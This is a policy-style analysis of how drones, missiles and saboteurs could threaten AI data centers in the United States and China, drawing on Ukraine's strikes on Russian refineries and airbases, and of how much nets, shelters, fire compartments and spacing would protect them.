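Some estimates put Ukraine's launches in early August 2026 at around 350 a day, about three times the 2025 rate (Voloshin, 2026, *Running on empty*). Even a defense that intercepted 97 percent of them would have let about ten through every day. On August 30, the governor of the Leningrad region announced that defenders had shot down 42 drones and that a drone crash had started a fire near the Kirishi refinery (Ivanyshyn, 2026, *Major oil refinery, airbase targeted by Ukrainian forces*). Intercepted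 drones can also cause damage. That month, falling debris started a fire among the storage tanks of a refinery in Yaroslavl.

### How much refining stopped

In autumn 2025, several news outlets reported that Russia had lost 38 percent of its refining capacity. Vakulenko traced the number to the 16 refineries Ukraine had attacked in August and September, which had a combined nominal capacity of 123 million tons a year, out of 327 million for the whole country. The 38 percent was an upper limit that would be reached only if every plant had been running at full capacity, each attack had stopped the whole plant and nobody had repaired anything.

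Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries reduced output much less than capacity, because Russia normally leaves at least a fifth of its capacity idle and many plants kept running in part or restarted quickly. Reuters' industry sources estimated that the strikes disabled 20 percent of capacity between August and October but cut output by only 3 to 6 percent, because refineries switched on idle units. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Strikes Take 20% of Russia’s Oil Refining Offline* (2025) reports both figures. Over the whole of 2025, Russian refining fell by 1.7 percent.

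The reserve no longer covered the losses in 2026. Estimates of those losses depend heavily on method, as two from the same week in May show. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian drones have knocked out nearly a third of Russia’s oil refining* (2026) calculated that 32 percent of refining was offline. Reuters counted plants that had stopped fully or partly and estimated about a quarter, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia loses quarter of its oil refining capacity due to drone attacks* (2026). In October Ukraine's defense ministry claimed more than 51 percent, according to Stanovych's *Ukraine says its strikes have knocked out more than 51% of Russia’s* (2026).

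Russian oil refining reached its low point in November. The Jerusalem Post's *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say* reports that Reuters' sources put refining at about 3 million barrels a day in mid-November, 45 percent less than in late October. The affected plants held about 54 percent of national capacity. According to NV, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy estimated 2.6 to 2.7 million barrels a day on November 23, half the level of October 30. Rystad uses tanker movements, satellite images, supply chains and industry contacts, so its estimates depend less on either government.

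The monthly averages show a smaller drop. The analytics firm Kpler estimated that Russia refined 3.2 million barrels a day in November and 4.2 million in October, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine’s strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels*. Russia typically refines 5.3 to 5.5 million in summer. So at the worst moment Ukraine had stopped about half of Russia's normal refining. The share of filling stations with gasoline fell from 90 to 49 percent between November 10 and 29, according to an app that collects customers' reports.

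### Repairs

A single attack rarely kept a refinery out of action for long in 2025. Several drones hit the Volgograd refinery on August 13 and 14, and it was back in full operation by August 25.

Some repairs in 2026 have taken far longer. The Moscow Times reported that industry sources expected the Moscow refinery to need at least half a year for repairs after two attacks in three days in June (*Moscow Oil Refinery Unlikely to Resume Production Until 2027*, 2026). Drones struck Tuapse, on the Black Sea, four times between April 16 and May 1, and Strategic Energy Map had found no report of a restart by October (*Tuapse refinery and oil terminal*, 2026). Most refineries fared better. S&P Global estimated that strikes shut down at least 26 refineries between January and July, and all but seven had resumed work by the end of August.

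Damage has become harder to repair partly because the drones carry more explosive and sanctions cut refineries off from Western parts. The oil company Rosneft has also stretched some repairs over several weeks to save money, according to Bloomberg's sources. But the repeated strikes probably matter most. Voloshin says Ukraine hits plants again before their output has recovered, so crews are always repairing the latest damage. Refining recovered during a lull in July, and a two-week lull in October again gave the plants time for repairs. Vakulenko says no single strike is fatal to the industry, but each one makes it harder to recover.

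### Nets, smoke and air defense

Russian refineries have put up nets, metal barriers and improvised covers over vulnerable equipment. The authorities have also experimented with smoke screens, and in August 2026 they reportedly began building frames for nets around a large electrical substation in Moscow.

Vakulenko noted in 2025 that such covers look comical to some people but had worked at the front. Later accounts are more pessimistic. Antoniuk reported that Rosneft acknowledged in a leaked document that such defenses could not guarantee a plant's safety from explosions or debris. A Ukrainian news digest from October 2026 called containers, nets and steel cables ineffective against drone swarms but gave no numbers.

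These judgments may both be right. Nets at the front are mostly used against small drones with a few kilograms of explosive, while the long-range drones that reach refineries carry tens of kilograms or more. A net's successes are also hard to see from outside, because a drone that explodes against one without harming the plant may never appear in the news. The fall in refining shows that nets and air defense together failed to protect the industry, but it doesn't measure how much damage they prevented.

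Russia's air defenses have to cover dozens of refineries as well as cities, bases and power stations, and moving a missile battery takes much longer than sending the next drones at a different target. Vakulenko concludes that the attacker has the advantage.

### Operation Spiderweb

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russia's long-range bombers with 117 small drones, by President Volodymyr Zelensky's count. Its agents had spent more than a year preparing. They smuggled the drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on trucks, whose drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying.

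Drones reached four bases: two in central Russia, near Ryazan and Ivanovo; Olenya in the Arctic; and Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. An attempt on a fifth base in the Far East seems to have failed when the truck caught fire.

Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion in damage. American officials estimated that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10. Analysts who compared satellite images found about a dozen destroyed or visibly damaged, all at Belaya and Olenya. Russia admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire at those two bases. Satellite images can miss holes from fragments, so the number hit was probably between a dozen and 20. That would be at most one aircraft hit for every six drones, even though the bombers stood in the open and the defenders had almost no warning.

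Russia's long-range radars and missile batteries were of little use, because the drones took off inside the area these defenses protected. Afterward, police searched trucks on Siberian roads, and the air force moved many of its surviving bombers to more distant bases. Russia also kept building aircraft shelters, although few are large enough for a strategic bomber. Attacks on airbases have continued. Witnesses reported strong explosions at the base in Yeysk, in southern Russia, on the same August night as the Kirishi fire.

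### How far the comparison with data centers holds

| | Refinery | Bomber base | AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flammable contents | Large stocks of oil and fuel | Fuel in aircraft and tanks | Cables, plastics, batteries, diesel |
| Spread of damage | Often limited to part of the plant | Limited to single aircraft if they stand well apart | Smoke, water or a power cut can affect a whole building |
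| Replacements | Imported parts; months under sanctions | None for bombers no longer in production | Chips and transformers; months to years |
| Value at risk | Average loss of several million dollars per attack | About $170 million per aircraft, by Ukraine's figures | About $3.9 billion in one Abilene building |
| Moving the work | To idle units at other plants | Aircraft can fly to another base | Only to sites with spare chips |

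A refinery has far more to burn than a data center, so a small warhead can start a much bigger fire there. But refineries are designed with fire in mind. Their units stand apart in the open air, most of the equipment is steel, and large plants have their own fire brigades. A data center's electronics can fail from soot or water that would barely affect a steel column. The fire risk at a data center is therefore lower than pictures of burning refineries suggest, but its equipment would survive a fire less well than the quick refinery repairs of 2025 suggest.

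Partial damage also affects refineries and data centers differently. Vakulenko estimates that destroying one of two identical units at a refinery would more likely cut its gasoline output by 30 percent than by half, because some stages have spare capacity. A training job may stop completely until engineers reorganize the work to run on the remaining chips.

Data centers differ from these targets most in value. An insurance broker estimated that by early 2026 drone attacks had done a little over 100 billion rubles ($1.29 billion) of direct damage to Russia's oil and gas sector. That is about a third of the value of a single Abilene building with its contents. Lost profits and other indirect costs brought the oil companies' total losses to more than ten times the direct damage. At a data center, direct damage could be a much larger share of the loss, which strengthens the case for protecting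 the building itself.

A stoppage would also be expensive, even if every chip survived. One Abilene building holds about $2.7 billion in computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's cost model. If that hardware stays useful for five years, leaving it idle for six months would waste roughly $270 million of its value.

The refineries' experience with spare parts applies well to Yandex, which is under similar sanctions, but less well to an American or Gulf owner, whose main problem would be waiting for delivery.

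Spiderweb offers a narrower lesson, that distance from the enemy doesn't protect a data center from small drones. Someone can launch them near a site thousands of kilometers from any enemy, and air defenses set up to detect missiles coming from outside may never engage them. Unlike Russia's bombers, a data center can't be moved after an attack. But a drone with a few kilograms of explosive, which can destroy a fueled bomber parked in the open, would wreck only a small part of a large hall, and the chips inside are out of sight.

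The refinery strikes are most informative about spare capacity. Russia lost a fifth of its refining capacity in 2025 with little effect, because other plants had idle units. A year later, the attacks were disabling more capacity than those units could replace, and output fell steeply. Data centers can shift work faster than refineries because data moves over fiber, while crude oil needs pipelines or trains. But an AI company that keeps nearly all its chips busy has much less spare capacity than the Russian oil industry had, so it would lose output from the first successful strike.

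## Could missiles, drones or saboteurs reach data centers in the United States and China?

Ukraine attacked Russia's refineries from across a land border, but an ocean separates the United States and China, and the data centers in Abilene, New Carlisle and Memphis are more than 9,000 kilometers from the nearest Chinese territory. That distance would give only partial protection in open war, because submarines, ships and bombers can carry missiles most of the way. The United States has had large numbers of such weapons for decades, and China is now acquiring them. A rival that wanted to attack in peacetime and deny it would have far fewer options, mainly sabotage and small drones.

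### Missiles that can reach American sites

Russia is the country best able to hit American data centers today, though it isn't America's main competitor in AI. Guillot, who commands the forces that defend North America, told the Senate in *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot* (2026) that Russian doctrine envisions firing conventional cruise missiles at the continent's critical infrastructure to weaken political will and end a war on Russia's terms. In 2025, Russian bombers patrolled near Alaska, and Russian cruise-missile submarines made long deployments in the Atlantic and Pacific.

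The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA, 2025) put China's total stock of land-attack cruise missiles at about 1,000 and Russia's at 300 to 600, and projected that each would have 5,000 by 2035. Far fewer could reach the United States at once, because a submarine, ship or aircraft first has to bring them within range.

DIA wrote that China was beginning to field cruise missiles that could strike Alaska, Hawaii and the West Coast. Ten months later, Guillot still said that China would have the option to strike with conventional sea- and air-launched cruise missiles "in the coming years", and that the new Shang III submarine would be among the vessels carrying them. The threat from these missiles is therefore probably still small.

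Geography also helps protect the largest American sites from Chinese missiles. Abilene is about 1,600 kilometers from the Pacific and Memphis about 2,500, so a missile with a range of 1,500 kilometers, fired from just off California, could not reach either. Both are only about 550 kilometers from the Gulf coast, but there is no public evidence that Chinese attack submarines patrol the Gulf.

China also has a conventional intercontinental ballistic missile, the DF-27. The Pentagon estimates its range at 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers, which would cover Hawaii, Alaska and parts of the mainland (Erickson 2025, *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM*). Guillot mentioned only Alaska. Even at 8,000 kilometers, the DF-27 could reach data centers in the Pacific Northwest but none of the three large campuses. Firing one would also be an enormous risk for China, because American commanders could not tell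 whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

ExecutiveGov reports that American intelligence agencies expect the number of missiles threatening the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The Defense Intelligence Agency's figures add up to roughly the same totals, with cruise missiles accounting for almost two thirds of the growth.

### Why low flight shortens the warning

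Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything that flies low and far away. A radar can detect a missile up to roughly 4.12 × (√*h* + √*m*) kilometers away, where *h* and *m* are the heights of the radar and the missile in meters. A radar on high ground, 700 feet up, can detect an airliner at cruising height from about 470 kilometers away, but a cruise missile at 300 feet only within about 100 kilometers.

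In 2021, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, calculated how many radars of each type an unbroken ring around the lower 48 states would need, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs Of Cruise Missile Defense May Top Benefits, Suggests CBO* (2021). The last two columns of the table apply the formula to those radars, for a missile that flies at 300 feet and 800 kilometers per hour. These figures are upper limits because hills and ground clutter shorten the radars' view.

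| Radar carried by | Height | Number for a full ring | Farthest view of the missile | Time until it reaches the radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground towers | 700 ft | 150 sites | 100 km | 7 minutes |
| Tethered balloons | 10,000 ft | 50 sites (75 balloons) | 270 km | 20 minutes |
| Converted airliners | 30,000 ft | 31 patrols (124 aircraft) | 430 km | 32 minutes |
| High-altitude drones | 60,000 ft | 23 patrols (64 aircraft) | 600 km | 45 minutes |
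| Satellites | about 600 miles | 78 | – | – |

Defenders would have to spend part of those minutes confirming the object was not a civilian aircraft. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* warned that even advanced command systems might not do this in time, and that an attacker could also overwhelm the defenses of one place.

CBO estimated that the cheapest cruise missile defense systems it examined would cost $75 billion to $180 billion over 20 years, and the most expensive about $465 billion. Breaking Defense describes the low end as the cost of protecting selected facilities, but CBO's summary gives it as the cost of covering the lower 48 states. Sherman (2021), in *CBO says homeland cruise missile defense system 'feasible but expensive'*, points out that an adversary could still defeat such a system by launching from close to the coast or a land border.

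CBO also doubted the money would be well spent, since an adversary had easier ways to attack, from truck bombs to ballistic missiles. Tom Karako, a missile defense specialist at CSIS, instead favored a thicker defense for a short list of political, military and economic centers. In 2021, no AI data center was valuable enough to be an obvious candidate for such a list, but several are now.

The United States did not build a nationwide system. Its long-range interceptors in Alaska and California are designed to hit nuclear missiles high above the atmosphere. Against cruise missiles, the country relies mostly on fighter aircraft, with permanent ground-based defenses around Washington. In April 2026, a senior official told Congress that the country's ability to defend itself was limited and becoming less effective (Department of War, 2026).

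### What Golden Dome would cover

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield for the whole country against missiles of every kind, from any adversary, which led to the Golden Dome program. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the program's director, General Michael Guetlein, set narrower initial priorities in September. They are to defend against surprise attacks on the country's leaders and attacks by "rogue" states such as North Korea. The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing radars and weapons, and the second, due by 2035, would add lasers and other new technology.

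In April an official told senators that Golden Dome would protect critical infrastructure (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), which could include data centers. But a Chinese or Russian strike on a data center campus in Texas fits neither of Guetlein's priorities, so owners have little reason to count on its protection this decade.

The Pentagon estimates the cost at $185 billion over ten years. CBO estimated in May 2026 that a system broad enough to carry out the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures cover different periods and probably different equipment. CBO had to design its own version because the Pentagon has refused to brief it on the real one.

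The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that the Golden Dome missile defense system could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, but most of that money would go to defenses that can't stop cruise missiles. About $743 billion would pay for 7,800 satellites that would shoot at long-range ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Only a layer of 35 regional sites, with Patriot and other interceptors, could engage cruise missiles. The Washington Times (2026) notes that this layer could give extra protection to cities, military facilities or national infrastructure.

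CBO chose 35 sites to give the whole country some coverage, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. That coverage would be limited against a missile flying at 300 feet. Even if all 35 sites were in the lower 48 states, each would have to cover a circle about 270 kilometers in radius, but its ground radar could detect such a missile at 100 kilometers at best. Radar satellites could extend the detection range, but the interceptors might still be unable to reach a missile attacking a data center halfway between two sites.

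CBO expects that its system could fully engage a small Russian or Chinese attack but that a full-scale attack would overwhelm it. A conventional raid on a few data centers might well be small enough to stop if the targets were near a regional site.

The program has held at least two large tests, including one in June at White Sands in New Mexico. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that a test with directed-energy weapons stopped every incoming drone and cruise missile, according to The Debrief. He appears to have meant the June test. The program's vice director described the tests more modestly in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), saying that they were for checking software and the links between sensors and weapons. The Pentagon has released few details. Without knowing the number of targets, their altitude and how much the crews knew in advance,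 it is hard to judge from the result how well the weapons would work in a real attack.

Funding is now the main uncertainty for Golden Dome. For 2027, the Pentagon requested only $398 million through the regular budget and $17.1 billion through a separate one-time bill, which the Senate majority leader considers unlikely to pass. Senate appropriators instead proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular amount, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The program still aims for a first working capability by summer 2028. *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (Seck, 2026) reports that the Army has so far earmarked one air defense unit to support the program.

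### How exposed Chinese sites are by comparison

American missiles could reach many Chinese data centers today. The Tomahawk cruise missile has a range of about 1,600 kilometers, and American submarines and destroyers have fired it in war many times since 1991. Bombers can carry other cruise missiles. The United States has bases in Japan, South Korea and Guam, while China has no allies or bases near North America.

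China's air defenses are also much denser than North America's. China has many batteries of long-range surface-to-air missiles, both Russian and Chinese-made, mostly around the capital and along the coast. They have the same problem with low-flying missiles as American radars do, and no foreign power has ever tested them over China, so any estimate of how many cruise missiles they would stop is speculative.

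Since 2022 the Chinese government has steered new data centers toward eight regional hubs, in a program called "East Data, West Computing". Three of the hubs surround Beijing, Shanghai and the Hong Kong area. The others are inland, and four of their main clusters, in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, are roughly 550 to 1,100 kilometers from the sea. The three American campuses are similarly remote, about 550 to 950 kilometers from the sea. But the waters off China are much more dangerous for an attacker's ships than those off the United States. An American ship that stayed far from the Chinese coast could probably hit the coastal hubs but not Gansu or Ningxia.

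It is harder to compare how concentrated the two countries' computing is. Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene together have about 3.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, a fifth of the total at all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. American computing may become even more concentrated. A Modern War Institute article lists several much larger projects, including an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas. If the same share of that site's power went to computing equipment as at Abilene, it would have about half as much computing as all 99 sites do now. The same article reports that 67 percent of planned American data centers are in rural areas, which takes them away from cities but doesn't spread the computing over more sites.

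No comparable public survey exists for China. The government wanted the eight hubs to receive more than 60 percent of new computing capacity by 2025, but each hub contains many separate sites. *Data Centers at Risk*, an opinion piece from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, says that China plans more than 300 data centers for joint civilian and military use. If so, China's computing may be more scattered than America's. Its shortage of advanced chips could explain this, since a company with fewer chips has less reason to build the largest data centers.

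Very little of either country's AI computing is underground. The Chinese company Tencent has a data center in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou, and several American firms rent out space in old mines. None of these sites is known to hold nearly as many AI chips as Abilene. Few companies are choosing to build underground, according to *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026).

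Both countries' companies also use data centers abroad, which are easier to reach than those at home. Iran has already hit American data centers in the Gulf. Chinese firms have invested heavily in data centers in Johor, Malaysia, which China's air defenses could not protect.

### Long-range drones need a closer launch point

A Shahed-136 flies 2,500 kilometers at most, so China could not send one to the American mainland from its own territory. It would have to launch from another North American country or from a ship. A disguised ship is plausible, since a Russian company has advertised a cruise missile launcher inside a standard shipping container since 2010. But there is no public evidence that China has placed attack drones in any North American country or on merchant ships nearby.

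China is more exposed than the United States to Shahed-type drones, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are all within their range of major Chinese cities. The United States now has its own cheap one-way attack drone, LUCAS, which it sent to the Middle East in late 2025. An attack from an ally's soil would need that government's consent and would make the ally a target for Chinese missiles, so these drones mainly threaten China in a war that has already spread to the region.

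An attacker would also find it hard to deny responsibility for a long-range drone strike. The drones take hours to arrive, which gives radar operators time to trace their course, and investigators can identify engines and electronics in the wreckage. A ship used to launch them leaves a record of port visits and satellite images. The attacker might obscure its role for some days, but a government that lost a $30 billion campus would have strong reason to keep investigating.

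### Drones launched inside the country

Attackers can avoid the problem of distance by launching small drones near the target, as Ukraine did in Operation Spiderweb. Israel used a similar method two weeks later, when its agents launched drones from inside Iran against air defenses and missile launchers. In both cases the attacking state was already at war or was just starting one, and it soon took credit.

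Nobody is known to have carried out such an attack in the United States or China. The FBI has stopped at least one smaller attempt. In November 2024 it arrested a man in Nashville who, according to prosecutors, planned to fly a drone carrying explosives into an electrical substation. He had no foreign sponsor, and the people he thought were helping him worked for the FBI.

A state could hide its role in a drone attack more easily than in a missile attack. Small drones are widely sold, and Guillot told senators that their owners are hard to identify. Drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia for 17 nights in December 2023, and the government has never publicly said who sent them. In *Statement by Director, Defense Intelligence Agency*, Adams expects the drone threat to the American homeland to grow, partly because it is hard to determine the operators' intent.

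The military has started to respond, but only around its own bases. Early in 2026, Guillot's command had one mobile kit for detecting and stopping small drones, and it expected more that spring. In the first hours of the war with Iran, a kit stopped drones over an important American installation. The kits go to military bases that lack adequate defenses, so operators of private data centers cannot expect to get one.

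China has some advantages in preventing such an attack. Owners have to register their drones under their real names, flights near sensitive sites need permission, and the police watch roads and cities closely. These controls would make it harder for a foreign team to prepare unnoticed for a year. But Ukraine's agents did so in Russia, which is also a police state, and small drones are easy to obtain in China because it makes most of the world's supply.

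Each small drone would wreck only part of a hall, so ruining most of the chips at Abilene would take either an operation much larger than Spiderweb or, with a lot of luck, a fire that spread.

### Sabotage

The best-known attack on American power equipment took place in April 2013 at the Metcalf substation near San Jose. Someone cut nearby telephone and fiber-optic cables, and then one or more gunmen fired more than 100 rifle rounds in about 20 minutes. They disabled 17 transformers and caused about $15 million in damage, which took 27 days to repair. The police have never charged anyone. Nobody lost power for long, because the grid operator could route electricity around the substation. An AI campus usually depends on its own substation, so it could keep running after such an attack only if it had a second power supply or enough generators.

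No publicly known act of sabotage has stopped a large AI data center in the United States or China. The clearest recent attacks on power for technology companies were in Germany. In September 2025, arsonists burned two pylons in Berlin and cut power to about 50,000 customers. An anonymous statement named a nearby technology park as the target. Another arson attack in January 2026 left about 45,000 Berlin households without power, some for days. In both cases the arsonists attacked the public grid, not equipment on a data center's site.

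American incidents in 2026 have so far targeted people more than equipment. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local data center, and that the FBI has stepped up its contacts with data center operators. It also cites a survey in which more than half of the industry professionals named human threats, from inside or outside, as the greatest security risk, though the survey measured worry and didn't count attacks.

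The best-documented case of an insider damaging AI work happened in China and involved software. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of its AI models, then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The company denied rumors of much larger losses. The intern apparently acted on a private grievance, but a foreign intelligence service could do similar harm by recruiting someone with the same access, and the victim might mistake the sabotage for an ordinary fault.

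Accidental failures make this kind of sabotage easier to deny. In October 2025, a failure at an Amazon data center in northern Virginia disrupted banks, logistics companies and government offices with no attacker involved. A saboteur who caused a similar failure might never come under suspicion.

Data centers are better prepared for intruders than for missiles. Jones reports that many have vehicle barriers, cameras, blast-resistant windows and doors that withstand forced entry, because owners have long worried about car bombs. These measures do less to protect the power lines and fiber cables outside the fence, and they do little against an employee with a valid badge.

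It is uncertain how far China or Russia would go in peacetime. Western governments have accused Russia of paying recruits to set fires and plant incendiary parcels in Europe, so it evidently accepts some risk of discovery. A US Army intelligence report quoted by SOFREP forecasts that adversaries will use commercial drones, sabotage and long-range conventional missiles to threaten key infrastructure. According to Warrior Maven, the same report predicts that the American homeland will probably no longer be a sanctuary in a large war. Neither forecast refers to a known plan against data centers.

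Sabotage of power equipment would probably disrupt an American data center for longer than a Chinese one. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says that only two American factories can make the largest transformers, while China produces more than 70 percent of the world's transformer steel. China could therefore replace a damaged transformer domestically, and in a war or trade dispute it could refuse to sell the steel to America's transformer suppliers. China would have more trouble replacing damaged chips, because it can't freely buy the best ones.

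## How much do netting, walls, spacing and burial help?

Hardening works best on a data center's outdoor equipment. Ukraine has built shelters for 235 of its transformers, and its energy minister says missile damage now takes a week to repair instead of months. The chips are harder to protect because they sit in huge halls with light roofs that could not carry thick concrete. An underground hall would keep out drones and many missiles, but at the size of the leading AI campuses it would be hard to cool and slow to build.

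Few owners publish what they spend on passive defense, so most of the costs in the table are rough.

| Measure | Helps against | Does not stop | Cost | Possible at a finished site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netting and cages | Small drones; sometimes one-way attack drones | Missiles | Lowest | Yes, quickly |
| Earth and concrete walls | Fragments and blast from a near miss; vehicles | Anything that comes from above | Low | Yes, if there is room |
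| Concrete shelters over equipment | Fragments, one-way attack drones | A direct hit by a heavy missile, though they may limit the damage | About $2–10 million per site in Ukraine | Yes |
| Fire compartments | Spread of fire, smoke and water | The hit itself | Small in a new building | With difficulty |
| Sealed air intakes | Smoke and soot | The hit itself | Small with liquid cooling, large without | Depends on the cooling |
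| Spacing between halls | Damage to two halls from one warhead | A separate weapon for each hall | Land and longer cables | No |
| Reinforced roof | Small drones, fragments, probably many attack drones | Large missile warheads | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars per large hall | Only with a new frame |
| Underground hall | Drones; many missiles, if deep enough | Attacks on power, cooling and entrances | 30–40% more than a surface site, by one estimate | No |

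### How blast weakens with distance

Engineers compare explosions by their scaled distance, Z = R / W^(1/3), where R is the distance from the charge and W is its weight. Any two explosions produce about the same peak pressure at the same Z. The formula uses a cube root because the energy of a blast is proportional to the weight of the charge and spreads through a volume that grows with the cube of the distance. A charge eight times as heavy therefore produces the same peak pressure at twice the distance.

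Defenders need only a little more spacing as drone warheads gradually get larger. When Russia replaced the Shahed's 50-kilogram warhead with a 90-kilogram one, the distance at which the blast falls to a given pressure grew by only 22 percent. For a cruise missile with 500 kilograms of explosive, that distance is a little over twice what it was for the original drone.

The same rule explains why it helps to make a warhead explode early. If a screen sets it off four meters from a wall instead of one, the peak pressure on the wall is about what a charge one sixty-fourth the size would cause at one meter.

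Whether a wall survives depends on how long the blast lasts as well as on its peak pressure. At the same Z, the blast from a charge eight times heavier lasts twice as long, so a wall that withstood the smaller charge may give way. The rule also assumes an explosion in the open. Inside a hall, the blast reflects off walls and ceilings, which makes it more damaging. The rule doesn't cover fire, fragments or a direct hit. Fragments can puncture a transformer or a coolant pipe well beyond the distance at which the blast would harm it.

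### Nets and walls around outdoor equipment

A net can entangle a small drone or make it explode a few meters short of its target. If the drone carries only a few kilograms of explosive, that distance can save a chiller or a transformer. A Shahed-type drone weighs around 200 kilograms and arrives at about 50 meters per second, so it will tear through a light net. A rigid steel cage has a better chance of setting off its warhead early, but the equipment behind the cage still has to survive the blast and fragments. Neither a net nor a cage would make much difference against a missile.

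Nets are cheap, and crews can put them up around a working site. They need repair after each hit and have to withstand wind and ice. They are particularly useful for cooling equipment, which needs airflow and so can't be enclosed in concrete.

Earth banks, concrete blocks and gabions (wire cages filled with stone) stop fragments flying sideways, weaken the blast just behind them and keep vehicles away. They would have been well suited to the drone that landed near Amazon's site in Bahrain in March and disrupted it without hitting the building. But they leave the building open from above, and the blast bends over the top and regains strength farther behind the wall.

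### Ukraine's transformer shelters

Ukraine has tried these measures on a larger scale than anyone else. It protects its transformers in layers. The first is gabions and sandbags against fragments, and the second adds a reinforced-concrete structure to withstand drones. Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal told parliament in October that the most effective designs have a rigid outer screen that detonates the weapon before it reaches the main structure, according to h.ua's *З вересня Росія завдала понад 350 ударів по українській енергетиці* (2026).

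Shmyhal reported that 235 transformers had second-level protection and that a ballistic missile had hit a protected site only once in six months. The low number of hits is weak evidence that the protection works, because Russia may have fired few ballistic missiles at these sites and a count of hits doesn't show whether the equipment survived. In August he made a more relevant claim, reported by the Ukrainian news site ZN.UA, that crews can repair a protected facility in a week even after a ballistic missile hits it. That would be a large benefit, since a new transformer can take two years to arrive. But Shmyhal is responsible for the program and gave no list of cases.

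A comparison of losses at protected and unprotected sites would answer much of this question, but Ukraine has not published one. Shmyhal said Russia had carried out more than 350 strikes on the energy system since September, damaging over 800 pieces of equipment, of which about 350 were lost. He did not say how many of the lost pieces had shelters.

Only a third of the transformers owned by Ukrenergo, the state grid operator, have reinforced-concrete protection, the member of parliament Serhiy Nahornyak told Radio NV in an interview summarized by Texty.org.ua. In October he counted four protected transformers out of 11 at the substations that supply Kyiv, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus. On November 3, Russia launched one of the largest attacks of the war on the grid and caused blackouts of more than a day in and around the capital. These blackouts don't show that the shelters failed,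 because most of the transformers had none.

The cost is hard to estimate because the program has been badly run. NV's *Price of concrete shelter for Kyiv power site surges to $10M* (2026) reports that the contract to fortify one Ukrenergo site near Kyiv was for 88 million hryvnias ($2.1 million) in 2025, and that a revised estimate in 2026 raised this to 420 million ($10 million). Nahornyak, who is investigating the increase, calls the shelter a completely standard concrete structure and thinks Ukraine could have built such shelters nationwide in one to two years.

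Another group of 26 shelters in the Kyiv region had a budget of 1.8 billion hryvnias, or about $1.5 million each. Focus reports that contractors had received 750 million hryvnias in advances but had not finished any of the shelters by November, after three changes of deadline. Work began before the designs were complete, and Ukraine's General Staff found that some of the designs did not account for drone strikes.

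Even the higher price is small for an AI data center. If the hardware at Abilene stays useful for five years, it loses about $12 million in value every day, whether it runs or not. A $10 million shelter would pay for itself if it prevented one day's stoppage of the whole campus. The total would be higher for a large campus in Texas, because construction costs more there than in Ukraine and there are several main transformers to protect. The shelters should still be worth the money to an owner who expects an attack, but would bring very little benefit to one who doesn't.

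Ivan Fedorov, the governor of the Zaporizhzhia region, told Radio Svoboda that surface shelters can stop a Shahed drone, but that Russia would use heavier weapons if it saw that Shaheds were failing. His region is putting two key substations underground, the first of their kind in Ukraine, and has spent nearly 4 billion hryvnias (almost $90 million) on all types of protection in a year and a half, according to DSnews. Surface shelters still help if they force an attacker to use missiles that cost a million dollars or more instead of $35,000 drones, because the attacker can afford far fewer missiles.

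Russia has also been hitting power line pylons with drones that carry a new type of warhead, and an energy specialist interviewed by Texty.org.ua thinks the lines can't be fully protected. Crews can usually replace a pylon much faster than a transformer, so it makes sense to use concrete to protect the transformers and keep spare parts for the lines.

### Changes to the halls themselves

Fire compartments limit the damage after a hit, though they don't stop the weapon itself. A fire-resistant wall with self-closing doors can keep flames, smoke and water out of the next part of the hall if builders seal every opening for cables, pipes and air ducts. Dividing an eleven-acre hall at Abilene into ten compartments would leave about $390 million of equipment and building in each, instead of $3.9 billion in one space.

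Dividing a new building into compartments mostly means adding walls and doors. In a finished building, crews would have to work around racks and thousands of cables, probably shutting down part of the hall. Each compartment also needs its own supply of power and coolant, or damage to one will still stop the others.

Sealing the air intakes can keep out soot, which may have been a serious danger at Yandex's sites. Smoke detectors outside the building can trigger dampers that close within seconds, and bunkers use blast valves, which the pressure wave pushes shut. Owners can add dampers or valves to many finished buildings. But a hall cooled with outside air can't keep running with its intakes shut, so its owner would first have to install a closed cooling system. Sealing is therefore cheap at a new liquid-cooled AI site but expensive at an older cloud site.

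Spacing prevents one explosion or fire from damaging two halls. It takes more land and cable, but at a rural site it doesn't have to slow the computers much. Light travels through 200 meters of fiber in about a microsecond, and companies already link halls over much greater distances. Packing chips tightly matters mainly within a hall, where short copper cables are cheaper and use less power than optical links.

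Dividing a campus into more buildings has a similar benefit, because an attacker would need more weapons to cause the same loss. By Epoch AI's figures, New Carlisle has about $2.2 billion in each of its 18 buildings, a little over half as much as a building at Abilene. But an owner cannot move finished buildings apart, and spacing achieves little if they all depend on one substation.

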